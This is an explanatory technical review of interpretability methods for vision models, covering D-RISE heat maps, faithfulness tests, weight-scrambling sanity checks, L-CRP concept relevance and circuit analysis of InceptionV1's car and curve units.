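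Because D-RISE multiplies the three numbers, a candidate gets a high similarity only if all three are high. D-RISE keeps the highest similarity for each masked image. The table shows three masks for a photograph with skis, ski poles and trees.

| Visible | Hidden | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis, poles | Trees | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Skis, trees | Poles | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
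| Poles, trees | Skis | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

D-RISE makes the heat map by adding up, for each region, the similarities of all the masks in which that region was visible. The skis get 0.72 + 0.36 = 1.08, the poles 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 and the trees 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46. The skis mattered most, but the poles helped too. Even the trees get a value above zero, because they were visible in some masks where the detector found the skis, so only the differences between regions are informative.

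A real photograph needs far more than three masks. Petsiuk and colleagues usually used 5,000, which took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN on an Nvidia V100 chip. The same runs can be used to explain every detection in the image.

### Ski poles, logos and taps

With D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors often used regions outside an object's bounding box. Ski poles helped a detector find skis, and a tap helped it find a sink. Inside the box, the Apple logo was important for detecting a laptop, and a cat's face mattered more than its body.

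To look for general patterns, the researchers aligned and averaged the heat maps of all detections in each COCO class. The upper body mattered most for detecting people, while the whole animal mattered for giraffes. The average map for sinks was bright above the bounding box. The researchers realised only after seeing this that COCO's labellers had not counted the tap as part of the sink.

D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector never returned, if an engineer supplies the box and class. In one photograph, YOLOv3 missed a backpack, but the heat map for the backpack's labelled box highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues inferred that the detector had useful features for the backpack but lost the detection at a later stage, perhaps in non-maximum suppression. But the map shows only which regions raised the similarity, and the similarity could have been low throughout.

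### Deletion, insertion and planted markers

A heat map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones the network relies on. In a deletion test, a program removes the image's pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks how similar the detector's best box is to the original detection. The score is the area under the curve of similarity against the share of pixels removed. If the similarity falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 while the first tenth of the pixels disappear, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

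Petsiuk and colleagues compared maps for YOLOv3's detections on COCO. They also reported how often a map's brightest point fell on the object.

| Method | Brightest point on object | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for each pixel | 52% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 42% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 85% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE did best in every column, though only by a small margin in deletion. The comparison favours it because the deletion and insertion tests use D-RISE's own similarity formula, while the other two methods explained only the class score. The first column is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. If a detector relies on poles to find skis, a faithful map may well have its brightest point on a pole rather than on the skis.

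To test D-RISE on a detector with a known bias, the researchers added misleading markers to COCO's training images. They put a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box, marked stop signs in a similar way, and trained YOLOv3 on the result. On ordinary photographs, the detector's AP was about 11 per cent lower for hydrants and 13 per cent lower for stop signs, and no worse for other classes. When they moved the dot to an empty part of an image, the detector found a hydrant there, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot at the top-left corner, which could have alerted someone who didn't know about the dots.

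D-RISE did less well in a similar test by Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*. They put a square marker beside the objects in 70 per cent of the training images, so the detector learned to use both the marker and the object. For an aeroplane, D-RISE highlighted only the marker. This may be because a mask usually shows or hides the whole of a small marker, while almost every mask leaves part of the aeroplane visible. If the detector can recognise the aeroplane from any large part of it, hiding one more cell makes little difference.

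Their own method, VX-CODE, starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the patch, or small group of patches, that raises the similarity most. It can therefore find regions that matter only in combination. It can also start with the full image and remove patches. The table gives results on COCO for DETR, a transformer detector, and for Faster R-CNN.

| Method | DETR, insertion | DETR, deletion | Faster R-CNN, insertion | Faster R-CNN, deletion |
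|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.867 | 0.152 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871 | 0.114 | 0.900 | 0.126 |
| VX-CODE, three patches at a time | 0.909 | 0.052 | 0.922 | 0.067 |

SSGrad-CAM++ uses gradients, like Grad-CAM, but was adapted for detectors. It beat D-RISE in all four columns, so gradients can produce good maps for detectors. VX-CODE's lead is less impressive than it looks, because it chooses patches by the same quantity that the tests measure. It also uses different patch orders for the insertion and deletion tests.

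Adding patches and removing them can pick out different regions. For one surfboard, adding patches picked out the board and the sea around it, while removing patches picked out only the board. These results are consistent because the sea can help the detector when little else is visible, even if the detector can do without it when the whole board is visible. A region's importance therefore depends on how much of the rest of the image is visible.

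### Scrambling the weights

Petsiuk and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of D-RISE maps for the same object, one from YOLOv3 and one from a smaller, less accurate version. The workers preferred the map from the better detector 50 per cent of the time and the other map 27 per cent of the time. This suggests that better detectors produce more sensible-looking maps, but such a map need not show which regions the detection depends on, since a program that traced the outlines of objects would also make sensible-looking maps.

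In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for classifiers' heat maps. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and made the heat map again. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. If a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its slopes are w₁ and w₂, so a map of the slopes has to change when the weights do. But some more elaborate methods produced maps that hardly changed.

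*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the check to Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO. The paper tested two methods based on slopes. Guided backpropagation passes slopes back from the output to the pixels and discards negative ones along the way. Integrated gradients averages the slopes over a series of images running from a blank one to the photograph. The paper also tested a version of each method that averages its maps over several noisy copies of the image.

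They scrambled the weights from the last layer backwards, a quarter at a time, until all were random. Then they judged by eye how the maps had changed for 15 detections, using six criteria, including whether the texture had changed and whether the map still traced edges. A score of 7 is best.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
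| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Averaging over noisy copies did not change any of the scores. The clearest failure was guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN. Its maps kept a checkerboard pattern even when every weight was random, although the pattern shifted across the image. On SSD512, its maps changed but still traced sharp edges in the photograph.

Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the detector matters more than the method. But they also observed that EfficientDet-D0 lacks the function that turns negative activations into zero, and without it guided backpropagation computes ordinary slopes. Part of the difference between the detectors is therefore a difference between methods. The researchers also contradict themselves, writing in their discussion that every method passed but in their conclusions that only EfficientDet-D0 did. With 15 detections and scores given by eye, the study can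 show that some maps are untrustworthy, but not how common the problem is.

Other slope-based maps, such as those from *ODAM* (2023), a method designed for detectors, do change when the weights are scrambled. But newer methods can have the fault too. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that when researchers damaged a classifier so badly that it could no longer classify anything, its Eigen-CAM maps still had a correlation of 1.000 with the originals. Eigen-CAM shows the strongest pattern in one layer's activations and doesn't use the network's output, so damage to later layers can't change its maps.

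D-RISE avoids this fault because its map is a sum of random masks, weighted only by how the detector's outputs respond to them, so it cannot trace edges in the photograph by itself. If a scrambled detector's outputs are unrelated to the original detection, the map has no meaningful pattern. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the check and reported that the maps became unintelligible, though they gave no figures.

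A map can pass the check without being faithful, since it can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region. Failing the check may not prove that a map is unfaithful, either. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a modified check by Yona and Greenfeld, who combined several objects in one image so that a trained network should respond to a different region from an untrained one. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, passed the modified one.

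### Problems with measuring faithfulness

D-RISE's masks cover parts of a photograph with blank patches, which are rare in training images. The detector might therefore respond to the patches themselves as well as to the loss of what they hide. Deletion tests have the same weakness.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much this matters for a transformer that classifies breast scans. They removed patches in four ways and compared several kinds of heat map with a random order of removal. The table shows deletion scores for the two best methods.

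| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Left out of the attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Blacking out patches in a random order did almost as well as following the best heat maps, so the test hardly separated good maps from useless ones. The "black" in this study was darker than anything in the scans, which probably made the effect stronger than usual. Leaving patches out of the attention avoids the problem, because the transformer then processes only the remaining patches. This isn't possible in an ordinary CNN, whose filters need a number at every position.

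Deletion scores also depend on the strength of the original detection. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) tested D-RISE on 600 pedestrians that YOLOv8s had found in two collections of driving footage, PIE and JAAD. The study used a deletion test for detectors from *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024). Heat maps for stronger original detections tended to score worse on this test, with a correlation of 0.76.

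Much of this difference arises because the deletion score scales with the similarity's starting value. If the similarity averages a quarter of its starting value during two deletion tests, a detection that starts at 0.8 scores 0.20 and one that starts at 0.2 scores 0.05, although the two maps are equally good. In PIE, the average score was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. Dividing each score by its group's average starting value gives 0.25 and 0.27, which removes most of the difference.

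When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, D-RISE's maps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD over most of the range of strengths. The detector and the method were the same, so a faithfulness score from one set of images may not hold for another. D-RISE had a much better average deletion score than Eigen-CAM (0.112 compared with 0.350, where lower is better), but Eigen-CAM is a weak baseline because it isn't designed to explain individual detections.

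### What a perfect heat map would leave out

Even if all these measurement problems were solved, a heat map would show only where the important pixels are. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin shows that a classifier's heat map of the evidence for a Siberian husky in a photograph can look essentially the same as its map for a transverse flute. Both maps highlight the dog, but neither shows what about the dog would suggest a flute.

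Two detectors can also combine the same regions in different ways and produce the same map. Suppose one detector finds a laptop only if both the logo and the keyboard are visible, and another finds it if either is visible. D-RISE shows each region in half of its masks. For the first detector, the logo and the keyboard each get an average value of 1/4, and every other region gets 1/8. For the second, the values are 1/2 and 3/8. In both cases the logo and keyboard are 1/8 higher than the other regions, so the maps look identical once their colours are scaled to the same range. But if a sticker covers the logo, the first detector misses the laptop and the second still finds it.

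Testing regions in combination, as VX-CODE does, can distinguish these two detectors, but it can't show how either of them recognises a logo. The detector might respond to the logo's outline, its brightness or any small shape in the middle of a plain surface, and the explanation would highlight the same pixels in each case.

People fill this gap with guesses. In the experiment with blue dots, YOLOv3 labelled one real fire hydrant as a bottle. Petsiuk and colleagues write in the text that the top of the hydrant looked like the top of a bottle, but in the heat maps' caption they attribute the mistake to the dot.

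If the students' account of the false gun alert in Baltimore County is right, a faithful heat map could have shown whether the software reacted to the crisp packet, the hand holding it or something in the background. But if the map had highlighted the packet, engineers still wouldn't have known whether its shape, its folds or the light reflecting off it triggered the alert. To find out what the network computes from those pixels, they would have to examine its channels and weights, which D-RISE does not use.

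## L-CRP traces a detection to channels inside the network

L-CRP (Concept Relevance Propagation for Localization Models) explains a detection by dividing its class score among the network's channels. It shows how much each channel contributed and which part of the image the contribution came from. It also collects example images so that a person can try to name the channel's "concept", meaning whatever the channel responds to. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) introduced L-CRP for detectors and for segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

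### Dividing a score among inputs

L-CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In LRP, a program runs the network on an image and stores the activations. It then treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

relevance passed to an input = (contribution of that input / sum of all contributions) × relevance of the unit

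An input's contribution is its activation times its weight. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and two inputs. One has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. The other has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. The contributions sum to 8, so the inputs receive relevances of 6/8 × 4 = 3 and 2/8 × 4 = 1. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

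This rule gives extreme results when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5, the sum is 1, and the inputs receive 24 and −20. A version called LRP-ε adds a tiny number to the sum to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly changes the example. LRP-z⁺ leaves out negative contributions, so the input with the positive contribution receives all 4 and the other receives nothing. LRP-γ gives positive contributions extra weight, and at a common setting the inputs receive 12 and −8. The versions can therefore give different results for the same unit and image, and researchers need experiments to choose between them.

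### From one box to a named channel

L-CRP starts from the class score of a single box and sets the relevance of every other output to zero. In the layer of interest, it sums each channel's relevance over all positions to get one number per channel. To find where a channel's contribution came from, it sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero and continues tracing relevance back to the pixels. This takes seconds and produces a heat map for that channel alone.

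The program then finds the images in a collection where the channel was most relevant and crops them to the parts that the channel's heat map highlights. A person looks at these patches and names the channel. For a sheep detected by YOLOv5, an ordinary LRP heat map highlighted the head and the middle of the body. The two most relevant channels in one layer seemed to respond to bright fur and to a face seen from the front, with ears sticking out on both sides.

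Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) had developed this approach for classifiers in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They selected images by relevance because a channel can be highly active without helping the decision. In one classifier, several channels responded to buttons and keys and would have looked interchangeable from their activations alone. For a photograph of a remote control, however, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

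### Faithfulness and complexity

Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP on two detectors trained on COCO, the medium YOLOv5 and the small YOLOv6, and on two segmentation networks. They adapted the deletion and insertion tests from pixels to channels. In the deletion test, they took 100 random predictions, switched off a layer's channels, most relevant first, and measured how far the class score changed. In the insertion test, they switched off the whole layer and restored the most relevant channels first. A higher test score is better in both cases.

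They also measured how hard the explanations would be to study. One measure is how much a channel's relevance varies between detections of the same class. The other is the share of channels a person would have to examine to cover 80 per cent of the relevance. The table gives both for YOLOv6, averaged over its layers.

| Ranking channels by | Deletion | Insertion | Variation | Channels to examine |
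|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 1.45 | 1.37 | 0.94 | 22.5% |
| LRP-γ | 1.34 | 1.72 | 0.56 | 17.8% |
| LRP-z⁺ | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.39 | 21.9% |
| Slope | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 27.3% |
| Mean activation | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 49.2% |

LRP-ε did best at deletion, but its results varied more than twice as much as those of LRP-z⁺. Dreyer and colleagues considered LRP-γ a good compromise. But 17.8 per cent of a 512-channel layer is still 91 channels, a lot to examine for one detection.

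They also concluded that relevance is more faithful than activation. On YOLOv5, all three versions of LRP beat activation in both tests, but on YOLOv6, mean activation almost tied with LRP-ε in the insertion test. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, found a clearer difference with a larger YOLOv6 that detects cars in drone photographs of floods. Ranking its channels by activation was only slightly better than ranking them at random.

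### The context score

L-CRP makes a separate heat map for each channel, so researchers can measure how much a channel uses an object's surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues defined a context score for this.

context score = positive relevance outside the object's box / all positive relevance, averaged over detections

If three quarters of a channel's positive relevance lies outside the box in one detection and one quarter in another, the channel's score is 0.5. For detectors the score will tend to be too low, because any background inside the box counts as part of the object.

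In COCO, people often appear with kites or on horses, beaches or surfboards, and YOLOv6 had channels for all of these that contributed to detecting people. The same channel can have different context scores for different classes. One channel that responded to wavy textures picked up bird feathers, but also the water around boats.

To check the scores, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of 60 detections with plain colours or noise, at full or half strength, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. These changes correlated with the context scores at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. Scores computed from activations correlated slightly less, at 0.71 and 0.66, and greatly overestimated the use of context. For example, a channel for a giraffe's spots is active on every giraffe in the picture, so most of its activation can lie outside the box around the giraffe whose detection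 is being explained.

This check compares one measure of relevance with another, so it supports the context score as a measure of where a channel's relevance comes from, but does not show that the detection itself depends on the context.

### Taking away the dog

Dreyer and colleagues changed the context around objects and checked how the detections changed. In one photograph, channels that responded to dogs were relevant to YOLOv6's detection of a frisbee. When the researchers painted out the dog, the detector missed the frisbee.

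They then switched off the dog channels without changing the pictures. The frisbee's score fell by about 6 per cent in images with a dog but hardly changed in images without one, so the channels affected the score only when there was a dog to respond to.

A fall of 6 per cent is small. The sigmoid function turns the score into a confidence, so a fall from 1.00 to 0.94 would lower the confidence only from 0.73 to 0.72. Painting out the dog had a much larger effect in the one example. The dog's influence may also pass through channels that the researchers did not switch off, or the painting may have changed the picture in other ways that affected the result.

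The effect was stronger for surfboards. Switching off three of a layer's 512 channels, all related to people, made YOLOv6 miss surfboards in four example photographs. Switching off surfboard channels had less effect on the detection of people. In the training images, 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person, so people can help the model detect nearly all of them. Only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard.

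### Whether the names are right

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that they named channels from their "subjective understanding" of the example images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a unit whose example images make it easy to rule out corn but hard to say what the unit does detect.

An example from Heydari and colleagues shows both the value of such names and the problems with them. For every car detected in the training images, they listed the relevance of each channel in one layer. A program sorted these lists into four groups, which turned out to be white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. In a new photograph, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. The program flagged this detection as abnormal because a channel the researchers had named "white vehicle side windows" was far more relevant than is usual for white cars. Such a warning could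 be useful, but the researchers give only one example and do not say how many correct detections the program would also flag.

That channel's name, "window", is doubtful. The four groups came from YOLOv6's stem, which applies the network's first filters directly to the image. Each filter covers only three by three pixels, so it can respond to a colour or a pale edge but can't recognise a car window. If the "window" channel is in the same layer, as seems likely, its name describes the pictures in which it mattered rather than what it computes.

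In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the names that various programs had assigned to units in the classifier ResNet-50. They gave each name to an image generator and checked whether the resulting images activated the unit. Images generated from earlier programs' names did so 45 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the researchers' own method, which discards names that fail the test. In a smaller network, the images that most activated one unit had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Generated images of curly dense coats activated that unit 98 per cent of the time, but images of small round beards did so only 26 per cent of the time. Dreyer and colleagues did not test their names in this way.

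A single name for a channel can also be too narrow. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel in the classifier VGG-16 that responded to faint white watermarks on photographs of safes, mops and whistles. It also responded to pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs, so removing the channel to stop the network from using watermarks might make the network worse at recognising pumas. All of these have thin white lines, but some channels respond to things with no obvious connection. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hairy dogs and mazes.

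Even imperfect names and examples can help people judge what a classifier relies on. Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border around images and another to ignore it, then asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had mattered. With channel heat maps and example patches, people were right 89 per cent of the time when the border had mattered and 73 per cent when it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants still rated the channel explanations the least clear of the five kinds tested.

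### Relevance and causal effect

A channel's relevance is its share of a sum, which can differ from the effect of removing the channel. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −3 to a unit that turns negative sums into zero. The unit outputs 1, and if its relevance is also 1, the basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 3, 1 and −3. The first input looks three times as important as the second, but removing either one lowers the unit's output from 1 to 0.

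In real networks, a feature can also contribute to the score without being necessary. A watermark did so in a photograph of a safe. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels that were most relevant in the watermark's region, the network still recognised the safe because it could use other features.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets the stricter standard that raising or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour its name implies. The frisbee and surfboard experiments partly meet this standard for a few channels, because the researchers suppressed those channels but did not raise them. The only evidence for most other channels comes from the deletion and insertion tests, which change many channels at once. Switching off channels can also put a network into a state that never occurs with real images, much as D-RISE's masks produce unusual pictures.

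### Background bias in concept methods

Other methods begin with a concept that a person chooses. Net2Vec, for example, trains a linear classifier on only one layer's activations to find the parts of an image that show a cow. If the classifier succeeds, researchers infer that the layer contains information about cows. But cows usually stand in fields, so the classifier might learn to use the field.

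In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested Net2Vec and a related method on seven networks, including the detectors YOLOv5s and DETR. For more than 50 concepts, they pasted the objects onto new backgrounds and computed the IoU between the area the linear classifier marked and the object's true area. The table shows how Net2Vec's IoU on some backgrounds differed from its average over arbitrary backgrounds.

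| Concept | Field | Road | Indoors | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | +10.9% | −6.8% | −17.8% | −27.5% |
| Cow | +8.8% | +0.2% | −19.1% | −17.9% |
| Horse | +8.0% | −0.1% | −12.5% | −15.1% |
| Cat | −1.9% | +2.1% | +8.4% | −0.3% |

Some of these results, such as the gains for cats indoors and cows in fields, fit the idea that the classifier relies on an object's usual surroundings. But the classifier did worse with cars on roads than in fields, although it should have done better there if it used roads as a clue. Part of the pattern may reflect how cluttered the backgrounds are. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that the methods are worse at finding wild animals on roads, but the losses they report are small. For the red fox, they were 0.9 per cent with Net2Vec and 2.4 per cent with the other method.

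Training the linear classifiers on objects with randomly replaced backgrounds improved their results on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. So at least some of the bias came from the examples used to find the concept, not from the network under study. A researcher could easily blame a detector for a bias that the explanation method introduced.

L-CRP doesn't train such a classifier, so it doesn't have this exact problem. But its example patches come from photographs of objects in their usual surroundings. A person who sees ten patches of surfboards in splashing water can't be sure whether the channel responds to the boards or to the water.

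### Context in agricultural networks

In November 2026, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi looked for channels related to context in classifiers of crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases (*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*). An earlier study had given such classifiers only a 20-by-20-pixel patch from a corner or the centre of each photograph. Most patches contained little or none of the plant, yet the classifiers were right 91 per cent of the time on the WeedCrop dataset, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

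Dalal and colleagues ran such patches through four CNNs and selected 50 channels in each of three layers per network. For each channel, a program searched for a rule that separated high-activation patches from low-activation ones, using measured properties such as edge strength or texture coarseness. The researchers then tested the rules on patches they had held back. The rules passed for 13,164 of the 48,013 pairs of a channel and a type of property (27 per cent).

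On average, 40 per cent passed in the middle layers and 12 per cent in the deepest. The comparison is uneven because a language model helped decide which properties to test in which layers, and the researchers tested edges, the most successful property, only in the middle ones. But the pass rate for one set of texture measures, which they tested at all three depths, also fell from 55 to 34 per cent.

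The results do not show that channels with such rules are more common where the bias is stronger, although they should be if they caused it.

| Collection | Accuracy on patches, points above chance | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations do not establish which features influence the classifiers' decisions. A channel that responds to edges in the corner of a photograph probably responds to edges on the plant as well. The researchers did not apply L-CRP to these networks or otherwise trace any decision back to such a channel.

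### How close L-CRP comes to a mechanism

With L-CRP, an engineer can find that channels responding to dogs contributed to a particular detection of a frisbee, how large their share was, and where the dog is in the image. L-CRP does not explain how the network computes a "dog" response from pixels, or why that response raises the score for frisbees.

Achtibat and colleagues also traced a channel's own relevance to the layers below. In VGG-16, a channel they named "animal on branch" was relevant to recognising a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. Much of that channel's relevance came from channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads.

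This begins to explain the mechanism, but only for a single photograph. Achtibat and colleagues note that other paths through the network may activate the same channel. The shares also don't show whether the channel needs both a branch and feathers or would respond to either alone. LRP computes the shares by multiplying the network's fixed weights by activations that change with every image. To learn what the channel does in general, an engineer would have to study the weights themselves.

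## Reading the car detector in InceptionV1 from its weights

InceptionV1 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, not an object detector. Its "car detector" is a single unit, or channel, that responds strongly to cars. Researchers at OpenAI studied the weights leading into this unit and found that it responds to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. Unlike L-CRP's relevance scores, which are computed for one photograph at a time, a correct reading of the weights applies to every photograph.

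### Units for objects that nobody labelled

A network can develop units that detect objects its labels never mention. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a CNN trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, using labels that named only the scene.

They first tested whether the network used objects at all. A program removed labelled objects from a photograph one by one, each time taking the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. A bed was among the last objects left in 87 per cent of bedrooms, but a window was among them in only 21 per cent. A bookcase was among the last objects left in 96 per cent of bookshops.

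The researchers then looked at the 256 units of the last convolutional layer. For each unit, online workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, with only the region that activated the unit visible. They named what the regions had in common and marked the exceptions. The researchers counted 141 units that responded to objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each for a different type of lamp. The other 115 may respond to textures or parts, or may not have been fully trained.

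The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how many kinds of scene the object was the best clue to (0.84) than with how common it was in photographs of these scenes (0.54). Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, and responding to beds helps the network label bedrooms correctly. A network with the same layout, trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, had 15 units for dogs.

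Zhou and colleagues also compared the units' responses with fully labelled photographs, because sixty images can mislead in the same way as the ten that Agrawal and colleagues warned about. Many units located their objects well, but this does not explain how a lamp unit computes its response.

### Pictures as names for units

The weights into a car unit make sense only to someone who knows what the units feeding into it respond to. Feature visualisation helps by producing a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. A program starts with random noise, calculates how much brightening each pixel would raise or lower the unit's activation, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. It repeats this many times without changing the network's weights.

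new pixel = old pixel + step size × slope

For a vertical-edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1, the slopes are the weights, so the left pixels grow darker and the right ones brighter, forming a vertical edge. The middle pixels keep their random values because they don't affect the activation. For a unit many layers up, the program gets the slopes by backpropagation and usually also penalises noisy patterns so that people can make sense of the picture.

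*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a unit whose most activating photographs all show dogs' heads. The photographs alone don't show whether the unit responds to snouts, a kind of fur or whole heads. The visualisation contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests a whole head. Unlike the photographs, which also contain grass and sofas, the visualisation contains only what raised the unit's activation.

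In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compares such pictures to variable names in a computer program. Good names make a program easier to read, but its instructions determine what it does, just as the weights determine what a network does.

### Windows above wheels

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the car unit in mixed4c, a layer a little past the middle of InceptionV1. Its inputs include units for windows, wheels and car bodies. Each input has a small grid of weights, one for each position relative to the centre of the car unit's field. A weight is positive where the input raises the car unit's activation and negative where the input lowers it.

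A toy version needs only two inputs and two positions.

| Input | Weight in upper half | Weight in lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +1 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +1 |

Suppose each input has an activation of 1 where its feature is present and 0 elsewhere. An upright car has windows in the upper half and wheels in the lower half, so the weighted sum is 1 + 1 = 2. An inverted car has wheels in the upper half and windows in the lower half, so the sum is −1 − 1 = −2, which the network turns into 0. If windows and wheels appear in both halves, the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. The unit therefore responds to how the windows and wheels are arranged, not just to their presence.

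Unlike relevance, the weights also show whether the unit needs both parts. The toy unit outputs 1 for windows alone. With an added constant of −1, it would output 0 for either part alone and 1 for both together. But a van also has windows above wheels, so the toy unit gives it the same score as a car. To distinguish them, the network needs more weights, perhaps from units that detect body shape.

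The real weights are harder to read. In many parts of InceptionV1, a layer first combines its input channels into a smaller number and then applies a filter of three by three or five by five pixels. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together to get one weight for each input and position. This leaves out the step in between, where the network turns negative sums into zero. For example, suppose the only input is 2 and it passes through two weights of −1 in turn. The combined weight is +1, so the input appears to contribute 2. In the network, the first product is −2, which becomes 0, so the input contributes nothing.

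Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. InceptionV1 has separate paths for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads, which inhibit each other and later feed into units for heads facing either way. Olah reports that when the team removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This lesion tested a prediction that could have failed, whereas the evidence for the car unit in *Zoom In* is the pattern of weights itself.

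### Ten units for curves

The team tested its reading of some simpler units much more thoroughly. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves in a different orientation. They had expected this to take a week, but it took months.

Visualisations of these units always showed curves, even when the program rewarded varied pictures. Photographs gave less clear evidence. Many of those that most activated unit 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers therefore calculated how much each unit in the layer below had contributed to its response. This calculation is exact for a single layer, because the unit's value before negatives are set to zero is the sum of the activations below, each multiplied by its weight. When they made pictures from these contributions, the pictures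 showed curves, such as the rim of a clock.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly they activated the unit. The groups were clear curves, imperfect curves, curves turned by more than 45 degrees, and images without curves, and they matched different levels of activation. When the researchers rotated photographs, one unit's response faded as the next unit's grew. They also drew their own curves, some of which activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness had little effect. Sharp angles activated the units less than rounded ones.

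The evidence that unit 379 detects curves is strongest for high activations. The unit fires for about 11 per cent of image patches, usually weakly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of the weak cases. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total activation. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed because looking at so many curves had caused afterimages.

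Most images labelled as curves also seemed to activate the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, which matter a great deal when clear curves are rare, and they did not calculate precision and recall. So a strong response from unit 379 is good evidence of a curve, but it is less certain that the unit responds to most curves in its orientation. A barely visible change to a drawn curve can also move the unit's activation by several standard deviations.

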